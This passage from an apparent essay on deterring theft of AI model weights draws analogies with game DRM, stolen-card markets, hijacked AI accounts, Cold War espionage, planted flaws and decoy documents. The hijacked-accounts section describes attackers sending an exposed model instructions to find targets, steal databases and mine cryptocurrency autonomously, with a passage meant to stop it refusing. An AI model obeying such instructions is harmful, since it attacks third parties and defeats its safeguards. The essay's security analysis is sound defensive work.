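Delay mattered because most games make 30% to 50% of their total sales in the first two months, by Dodd's estimate. The protection took one programmer three to four weeks, less than 2% of the programming time on the project. It also added about an hour to the two hours needed to prepare a disc, and made the game very hard to debug. Dodd worried most that it would trigger on a legitimate copy, so the testers had a separate plan for every place where it could. He also kept a switch that would remove all the protection before release if he lost confidence in it.

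The evidence covers only one game, which Dodd helped to make. He couldn't measure how many extra sales the protection produced, and the comparison with the earlier Spyro game doesn't show which of the changes caused the delay. But the pirates' confusion is good evidence that delayed faults are hard to find. Defenders who plant hidden errors in model weights hope that thieves will have the same trouble.

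His account also suggests that strong protection can attract some attackers. Crackers worked for prestige, and the longer a game held out, the more prestige there was in cracking it first. The group that finally cracked the game thanked the programmers for such interesting protection. Someone who steals weights to sell them would presumably feel differently, but the hobbyists who might repair a published copy could be much like the crackers.

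Dodd thinks the group got past the disc check, which ran only once, and then restored the program to its original state so that it passed the later checksums.

### What a delay is worth

Denuvo, a commercial copy-protection system that publishers have used on PC games since 2014, gives each buyer's copy a ticket tied to that buyer's hardware. The economist William Volckmann studied 86 games with Denuvo released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022 (heise online's *Games*). Some were cracked quickly, while others stayed protected for months. He found that neither price nor reviews predicted how quickly a game was cracked, so he treated the timing as random and compared the revenue of cracked games with that of games still protected.

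Volckmann estimates that a crack soon after release reduces a game's total revenue by 20% on average (Tom's Hardware, *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*). The loss shrinks with each week the protection lasts and is close to zero after week 12. He sees little reason for publishers to keep Denuvo on a game beyond three months, especially as customers dislike it.

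The estimate depends on the timing being random. Failing to find a predictor among 86 games is weak evidence that none exists, and crackers may start with the games they expect to be popular. Still, it is one of the few measurements of what people do when an illegal copy doesn't work yet, and some of them evidently buy the game. But publishers kept about 80% of their revenue even with an early crack, so most customers would not have pirated the game anyway.

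A delay takes away more of the value of stolen model weights when the thief's advantage would have been short. The thief in the earlier example who copied Claude Fable 5.1 on its release had about nine weeks before a free model caught up. Spyro's protection held for about that long, so a similar delay would have used up his whole lead. A thief who wants a hacking tool has a lead of about six months. If the tool would have been equally useful throughout, a nine-week delay removes about a third of its value, which is less than the 40% needed to deter even the criminal seller. Someone who wants dangerous knowledge that no free model offers can wait out the delay.

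### When one crack serves everyone

It doesn't matter that most people can't remove a game's copy protection if one skilled person can remove it and share the result. Similarly, one thief's repair of a stolen model could serve all the others. For years, game publishers' main advantage was that skilled crackers had to start again with each game. Removing the copy-protection software Denuvo from a single title could take months.

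In early 2026 crackers found a single method that works on many games. It uses a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system, to intercept Denuvo's checks and return false answers, so the game behaves as if it were on the buyer's computer. Pirates had *Resident Evil Requiem* within hours of its release, according to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses*. The method spread even though it runs badly on many Intel machines and puts users at risk by requiring them to turn off some of their computer's security. Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end* reports that every PC game known to use Denuvo can now be cracked or bypassed, apart from a few virtual-reality titles.

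Volckmann's figures come from the years before this, when a protected game might sell for several weeks without competition from pirates. If bypasses keep arriving on the first day, the benefit he measured will mostly disappear. Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, said in March that it was working on a countermeasure. New games may regain some protection, but old ones won't, because the pirated copies in circulation already work.

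Very few people seem to be behind these cracks. In September 2026, Denuvo sued an anonymous cracker called voices38 over 26 games, apparently its first such case in an American court (Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*). voices38 removes the protection in the traditional way and had recently released five cracked games in one day. Denuvo hopes to identify the cracker through payment details, since someone has to buy each game before cracking it. The group behind many of the hypervisor bypasses closed after Irdeto went to court, but cracks kept appearing (Tagliaferri, in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*).

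Developers that lock their weights would run the same risk if they all relied on one design.

### When buyers can't tell good from bad

Thieves who want to sell what they steal also face buyers who may not trust them. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after American slang for bad used cars, the economist George Akerlof explained how distrust can ruin a market.

Suppose that used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. If buyers could judge the cars, every car would be sold and both sides would gain. Now suppose that only the owners know how good their cars are, and a buyer offers $1,000. Owners who value their cars at more than that keep them. The cars still on offer are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to the buyer, which is less than the $1,000 price. A lower offer doesn't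 help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price p, the average car on sale is worth only 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody buys.

*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) applied this to the chat channels where criminals advertised stolen card numbers and bank passwords. Many of the sellers were cheats, whom other criminals called rippers. Buyers had to allow for the chance of getting nothing, which acted as a tax on every deal. Criminals with trusted partners could avoid the tax by dealing only with them. That left the open channels to newcomers, people without connections, and the rippers who cheated them.

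On this account, the very low prices in the channels were a sign of poor goods, since a thief who could easily turn a card number into $1,000 would be unlikely to sell it to a stranger for a few dollars. Herley and Florêncio give another possible reason for the prices: card data was easy to steal and hard to turn into cash, so even a genuine number might have been worth little. They also argue that security companies had greatly exaggerated the size of this trade, and that the publicity attracted new criminals who made almost no money but did a lot of damage. A developer that advertises how many billions its weights are worth may have the same effect.

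Buyers' distrust could deter a thief even if the developer did nothing to the weights. The criminal seller in the earlier example needs $3 million for a file that would be worth $5 million if buyers were sure it was genuine and intact. If they put the chance of that below 60%, they will offer less than $3 million, and the theft isn't worth attempting. Locks, hidden errors and decoy copies would give buyers reasons for doubt, and so would fraudsters, who will try to sell fake weights whatever the developer does. But distrust deters only a thief who has to find a buyer. A rival firm or a state that steals for its own use can take its time testing the file, and a criminal who steals on commission already has a buyer.

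### How sellers win back trust

Akerlof noted that honest sellers respond to distrust with guarantees and brand names. Sellers of stolen card data have responded in similar ways, by offering free samples, building up ratings on forums, using middlemen who hold the payment until the buyer has tested the goods, and refunding buyers for cards that the bank had already blocked. These practices help explain why the trade survived despite the rippers, but they would work less well for model weights.

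A seller could let a buyer ask the stolen model questions, but a fraudster could pass those questions to the developer's paid service and send back its answers. That wouldn't work with an unreleased model, but a short trial still wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only in long tasks. Similarly, the first levels of a cracked Spyro game played normally.

Sellers build a reputation through repeated sales, and hardly anyone will steal more than one frontier model. A hacker already trusted for selling other stolen data could have some credibility. Refunds are awkward because the buyer can keep a copy of the file, and so can any middleman who tests it. A seller might therefore do best to run the model and charge for access. Customers could then pay a little at a time and leave if the quality was poor, but the seller would need chips and would be easier to find.

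### Hijacked AI accounts

Criminals already steal passwords and access keys from people who pay for AI models, then use the models themselves or sell the access. Google's threat researchers found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The best ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, which that discount would cut to $6. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said such thefts had grown significantly in 2026.

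The AI companies look for signs of this and block the accounts, so some sellers promise a free replacement. Without one, a buyer whose $200 account is blocked after one day of a 30-day month gets less than $7 worth of use, about 97% less than the full month's value. This risk may explain part of the discount, but stolen passwords also cost very little to copy. The largest discount the researchers saw was 97%, which was not typical.

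A guarantee passes the risk of blocked accounts to the seller, which makes fast blocking more effective. If each account lasts three days, a seller who charges $6 a month needs ten to serve one customer, so he loses money unless he can steal them for less than 60 cents each. If each lasts one day, the limit is 20 cents. Sellers do offer the guarantee, which suggests that they have plenty of accounts in reserve or that blocking is slow.

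Other attackers look for AI systems that companies have left open to the internet. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses (Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). Most of the requests were scans or attempts to use stolen keys, and automated scanners probe almost everything online, so the total isn't a count of serious attackers. But one group sent the decoy its full instructions for an attack, in which it told the model to find targets, steal databases and install programs that mine cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The group also wrote a long passage meant to persuade the model not to refuse.

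Symantec gives three reasons for using someone else's model: the victim pays, the attacker stays anonymous, and the provider bans the victim's account instead of the attacker's. Stolen weights would also give the attacker privacy and freedom from bans, but they wouldn't cover the cost of chips. Google's researchers also saw criminals and state-linked groups, including a Chinese espionage group, break into companies' cloud servers, install their own AI models and run them at the victims' expense. These attackers already had models they were content to use but lacked the computing power to run them.

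The trade therefore shows strong demand for cheap, anonymous AI, but much less clearly demand for weights. It may even reduce demand for weights, because a petty criminal who can rent a frontier model through a hijacked account for a few dollars a month has little reason to pay for a file he can't run. The exceptions are people who need the model without its safeguards, which usually still apply on a hijacked account, and people who need to be sure that nobody will cut them off.

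Anthropic or OpenAI can make a hijacked account worthless at any time, even if its password has been passed on many times, because every request goes through their servers. Stolen weights run on the thief's own machines, so they keep working after the developer discovers the theft, unless they need a key the thief didn't get.

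## Where the comparisons fail

Devaluation protects model weights less well than it protects phones, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights, while a phone gang has to steal thousands of handsets to make a living. If a lock deters four in ten phone thieves, roughly four in ten would-be victims keep their phones, but a developer loses control of its model the first time anyone succeeds. Suppose the criminal, the rival firm and the state from the earlier example each make one attempt, with chances of success of 10%, 20% and 50%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If devaluation deters both the criminal and the firm, that chance falls only to 50%, because the state is both the most likely to succeed and the hardest to deter.

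Phone thieves and poachers mostly sell what they take. When buyers pay less, thieves earn less, and they notice the lower price even if they know nothing about phone locks or dehorning. The most capable weight thieves would use the copy themselves, so they wouldn't learn of a new protection through a falling price, which is another reason devaluation is a weaker deterrent against them.

Testing and repair also favour the weight thief. He can measure how much ability his copy is missing by running public benchmarks and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. If he retrains the copy, the same benchmarks show whether the repair is working, though they may miss rare faults.

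### Running costs and ageing

Anyone can use a phone, but running a frontier model takes scarce chips and skilled engineers. This makes devaluation a stronger deterrent, because the thief has to pay those costs however badly the copy works. Suppose the rival firm would earn $300 million from an intact copy and spend $100 million on running it, which leaves the $200 million assumed earlier. If devaluation halves the earnings and the firm still needs as many chips, only $50 million is left. The copy's value to the firm has fallen by three-quarters, just enough to deter the theft. Running costs matter much less to a state that values the copy at billions of dollars.

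Weights also lose their value faster than most stolen goods, so any delay is more effective. Thieves took ten years to learn to reprogram car immobilisers, and many cars were still worth stealing by then. But a stolen general assistant would lose most of its lead over other models if a lock held for six months.

### Too few thefts to study

The dehorning study could detect a change because poachers had killed 1,985 rhinos in the reserves it covered. The public record of stolen frontier weights contains only one or two leaks. If two thefts a year came to light on average and devaluation halved that number, researchers would need about 23 years of records before devaluation and another 23 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a year with no known thefts would be weak evidence that devaluation worked, because at an average of two a year, about one year in seven would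 have none by chance.

Secrecy makes the problem worse, because if a state steals a model and nobody notices, the record looks the same as if the state had been deterred. A developer could instead count attempted break-ins, which are presumably more common than successful thefts, but an intruder who only steals a password leaves little evidence of which file he wanted.

### What spying did for East Germany

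State espionage is a closer comparison than street crime. Governments steal designs and documents for their own use, and the owner keeps the original, so the theft can stay secret for years.

East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, ran a large programme of industrial spying, partly because Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to communist countries. Its informants were often mid-ranking engineers in Western companies. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimated what the programme was worth between 1970 and 1989, using a Stasi database that gives the date, source and subject of each item. The analysis covered 151,627 items across 16 sectors of the economy, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020).

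Glitz and Meyersson matched each item's keywords to an industry, then tested whether East German industries that received more information caught up faster with their West German counterparts. They compared total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. They estimate that without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association puts the return at roughly €10 billion a year.

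An industry that was about to improve anyway might have asked for more spying, which would make the spying look more useful than it was. The working paper *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) partly addressed this by looking at informants who suddenly stopped reporting, and estimated somewhat larger effects. The information also had no effect on West Germany's productivity gap with other developed countries, as expected if the method works.

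The size of the gain is less certain. The working paper put the gap between the two Germanys in 1989 at 189% and estimated that it would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without the spying, a much smaller effect than in the final version. It also found that stolen information tended to crowd out East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis argued in 2008 that the programme failed for that reason, and because spying's secrecy conflicted with the openness science needs. Glitz and Meyersson agree that it harmed research but conclude that it benefited East Germany overall.

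If the programme returned close to €10 billion a year, partial devaluation would not have stopped it. The Stasi department in charge had about 260 full-time staff at the end of 1988. Even if the programme, including its informants, had cost €1 million a year per staff member, the West would have had to remove more than 97% of the gains to make it unprofitable. That is close to the 98% threshold for the state in the earlier example, which used invented figures.

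Most of the gains came from relatively few high-quality items. This is encouraging for a developer, because it suggests that spoiling a few files could remove most of what a spy service gains. But a frontier model's weights would surely be among the most valuable items. The gains were also larger in industries that were already close to the West German level. If the same holds for AI, the laboratories that benefit most from stealing weights will be those nearly as good as the victim, which would also be the best at repairing a damaged copy.

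### Whether weights need unwritten know-how

Stolen designs are not always so useful. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but China has struggled to bring its fighter jets up to the American standard. Their argument contradicts what the paper calls the "advantage of backwardness," a common assumption among international relations scholars that a country that is behind can catch up cheaply by using research that others paid for.

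Copying a fighter aircraft is difficult partly because small faults matter so much. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) gives the example of the F-35, which has only one engine, so even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable. Software has faults too. In an article for War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli cite an error rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a fighter with a million lines of code would have 5,900 defects, and modern fighters have several million lines. The thief can't learn from drawings how to find and fix these defects. The people who built the aircraft learned that by doing it, and much of what they know is not written down.

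However, USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission in 2014, credited the improvement in Chinese weapons mainly to better manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it obtained by espionage. On this view, a lack of know-how delays thieves only until they can manufacture well, after which they will gain a great deal from stolen technology.

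Using stolen weights arguably takes very little unwritten know-how compared with copying a fighter engine, because the file is a finished product. A thief with engine drawings still has to learn to make parts that almost never fail, whereas a copied weights file is identical to the original. Stealing a training method would be more like stealing an engine design. A model also doesn't have to be nearly as reliable as an engine. A programmer can make good use of a model that gets one answer in twenty wrong, as long as he checks its work.

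A frontier model also depends on much that isn't in the weights file. A thief needs some engineering to run the model at all, and more to serve it cheaply to many customers, perhaps on another manufacturer's chips. The developer's engineers also know which prompts, tools and settings get the best results from it. And the thief can't learn from the weights how to build the next model, so the advantage ends when this one is out of date.

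How much hidden knowledge a thief needs depends on what the thief wants to do. Running the model probably takes far less than building an engine, and many AI laboratories already have that knowledge from running their own models. Building a successor to the model may take as much as building an engine. The need for hidden knowledge therefore gives little protection against a rival laboratory that wants to use the model now, but rather more against a government with no AI industry.

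### Planted flaws and the Farewell affair

Small faults in complex technology are hard to find, so a defender can add some on purpose. The United States did this to the Soviet Union in the 1980s and tried it on Iran in 2000. There is no good evidence that either operation reduced later attempts to obtain American technology.

In 1981, French intelligence received about 4,000 KGB documents from Vladimir Vetrov, a Soviet colonel whom it code-named Farewell. The documents described Line X, the part of the KGB that collected Western technology, and included a list of what it still wanted. Weiss, who worked for the National Security Council, describes the American response in *The Farewell Dossier*. In January 1982 he proposed letting Line X obtain products from the list after the CIA had altered them to seem genuine on arrival and fail later. By his account, doctored computer chips got into Soviet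 military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and faulty plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory.

Weiss believed the plan would work even if the Soviet Union discovered it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything Line X had collected. A few flawed products could devalue thousands of sound ones. A developer that planted errors in some copies of its weights would hope for the same effect.

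But the flaws could have deterred the KGB only if it knew about them, and the Americans involved disagree about whether it did. Weiss writes that nobody ever detected the programme. According to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage Helped Crush Soviet Economy*, Thomas Reed, who served with Weiss on the National Security Council, claimed that the Soviets eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology and could no longer tell what was sound. If Reed is right, the KGB had a reason to steal less, but that doesn't show that it did.

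Soviet collection in Europe did collapse, but Weiss attributes this to the CIA warning allied governments, after which about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources were expelled or exposed. Removing the spies, rather than spoiling the goods, seems to have stopped the collection. The KGB's incentives may also have weakened the effect of the flaws. Weiss says Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its collection requirements. If its officers earned promotions by filling those requirements, a product that failed years later in a factory would have done them little harm, much as a rhino poacher loses nothing when the final customer gets bad horn.

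#### The pipeline explosion

The best-known part of the story is also the most doubtful. In a 2004 book, Reed wrote that the CIA had planted a fault in pipeline software that the KGB was stealing from a Canadian supplier. The software supposedly worked normally for a while, then raised the pressure in a Siberian pipeline until it blew up in 1982, in an explosion visible from space.

Nobody has produced documents that confirm this. *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, retold the story but relied largely on Reed's memory. The Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, had found no primary sources or government documents about the explosion. Weiss's account mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no sabotaged software and no explosion.

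Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB office in the region at the time, called Reed's story "rubbish" in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He said the only gas explosion there that year happened in April, when a badly laid pipe rose out of a swamp on a warm day, then shrank and snapped in the cold that night. The fire spread to a second pipeline 12 metres away, nobody was hurt, and workers repaired the damage in a day. A KGB officer had good reason to deny that the CIA had fooled his service. But the timing also makes Reed's story less plausible. If this was the explosion he meant, the CIA would have had to alter the software, get it into Soviet hands and have it installed within about three months of Weiss's proposal.

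Another KGB veteran told the newspaper that the service thoroughly checked what it secretly bought. Whether or not that was true in 1982, a government that has heard the Farewell story would be unwise to use stolen weights for anything important without checking them.

### Operation Merlin

In Operation Merlin, the CIA used a former Russian nuclear engineer to offer Iran deliberately flawed plans for a firing set, the device that sets off a nuclear weapon. Business Insider's *Here's The Story Of A Spectacular CIA Screw-Up* describes building one as among the most significant hurdles to making a bomb. The CIA hoped Iran would waste years on parts that could never work, according to the German broadcaster DW.

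The plans were dangerous to hand over because they had to be mostly right to be convincing. The journalist James Risen, who revealed the operation in 2006, wrote that the engineer spotted a flaw immediately. Middle East Eye's *'Operation Merlin'* recounts that the CIA disputed this at the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former officer accused of giving Risen the story. If Risen was right, Iranian experts might also have spotted the flaw, corrected it and kept everything else, in which case the operation would have helped the programme it was meant to delay.

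There is no proof that Operation Merlin helped or hindered Iran. Porter (2015), in *CIA Found No Magic in Operation Merlin*, reports that the Iranians never responded. A writer at Arms Control Wonk (2008) noticed that reports of a Russian scientist guiding Iranian experiments sounded much like Merlin, but that resemblance is not evidence that Iran used the plans. The operation was also slow to prepare. Work began in the summer of 1996, and reverse-engineering a functional design took nine months, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Leak Trial of CIA Whistleblower Jeffrey Sterling*. The CIA handed over the plans in February 2000. If an AI developer took three and a half years to prepare a decoy model, it would be obsolete by the time it was ready.

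A decoy model has the same weakness as the Merlin plans. To fool a thief who runs benchmarks, it has to score about as well as the real model, so it must have most of the real model's abilities. A developer could limit the risk by using a decoy no better than the free models, but a thief who expected more would soon notice.

### Fake documents

Computer scientists have tried to make more work for thieves by hiding real documents among fakes. In *FORGE*, Chakraborty, Jajodia and colleagues (2019) assume that hackers will eventually get into a company's network. Their software makes many slightly altered versions of each technical document, so a thief has to work out which version is genuine.

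A later system, WE-FORGE, needs less preparation. Abdibayev, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Using Word Embeddings to Deter Intellectual Property Theft*, describe how it works:

1. Software learns from thousands of documents in the same field which terms appear in similar contexts, and groups related terms together.
2. It picks out terms in the real document that are important enough to matter, but not so central that changing them would give the fake away.
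3. It replaces them with related terms, close enough to be believable and different enough to be wrong.
4. It varies the replacements from one fake to the next, so that a thief can't find the original by comparing versions.

The researchers gave readers a computing patent along with 12 fakes and offered bonuses to those best at finding the original. Someone guessing at random would be right 7.7% of the time. Readers recruited online picked the real patent first 23% of the time, and graduate students in computer science did so 31% of the time. For chemistry patents, the figure was about 12%. The graduate students spent about 20 minutes on each set, compared with 12 for the online readers. Working at the graduate students' speed and accuracy, someone who stole 1,000 patents protected this way would need more than 300 hours to read all the sets and would still pick the wrong version more than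 two-thirds of the time.

This shows that the fakes are believable, not that they deter theft. The participants weren't deciding whether to steal anything, and they could only read the documents. Real engineers could also test a design, consult colleagues or compare it with the company's products. Denisenko, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Psycholinguistics-Inspired Method to Counter IP Theft using Fake Documents*, have since added a measure of how surprising readers find each word, with the same aim of making a thief spend time and effort.

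Fakes work before anyone notices the break-in, an advantage that would carry over to weights. Abdibayev and colleagues cite a Symantec estimate that companies take 312 days on average to discover an attack through a previously unknown flaw. In that time, free models could overtake a stolen general assistant, so a response that starts only after the theft is discovered may come too late.

Hiding the real version among fakes suits training secrets better than weights. A thief can test 13 weights files on the same benchmark and keep the best one. Testing 13 versions of a training method means paying for 13 training runs, though small runs might be enough to expose the worst fakes. The company's staff also need a way to tell the real version from the fakes. FORGE gives each document a hidden code that authorised users can check with a private key, so the fakes won't fool an insider who has the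 key or an intruder who steals it.

### How the goods compare

Devaluation worked best when stolen goods kept little of their value, thieves couldn't restore what was lost, and they had no good alternative. Model weights compare unfavourably on nearly every factor unless the developer encrypts them and guards the key.

| Good and measure | What the thief still had | Could thieves restore the rest? | Main alternative | Result |
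|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones: activation lock | Parts, and sometimes the owner's accounts | Often, with passcodes or reset software | Other makes of phone | Early falls in some cities, but thefts in London later rose |
| Cars: immobiliser | Little without the key | Rarely; reprogramming took about ten years to learn | Older cars, until most had the device | Thefts down about 40% |
| Rhinos: dehorning | Stumps and regrowth | No, but the horn grows back | Horned rhinos elsewhere | Poaching down about 78% |
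| OxyContin: pills that are hard to crush | The drug, if swallowed | Partly, by baking, freezing or soaking | Generic pills and heroin | Misuse down about 40%, but many users switched |
| PC games: copy protection | Nothing until someone cracked it | Yes, and one crack served everyone | Buying the game | Some sales protected for up to 12 weeks |
| AI accounts: blocking | Nothing once blocked | No, but sellers supplied new accounts | Other hijacked accounts | The trade continues |
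| Stolen designs: planted flaws | Whatever was sound | Yes, if they found the flaw | Their own research | No known fall in attempts |
| Model weights: watermarks, locks, removed abilities or encryption | From almost everything (watermark) to nothing (encryption without the key) | Often cheaply, by retraining; not if encrypted and the key is safe | Unprotected copies, free models and distillation | Nobody has measured it |
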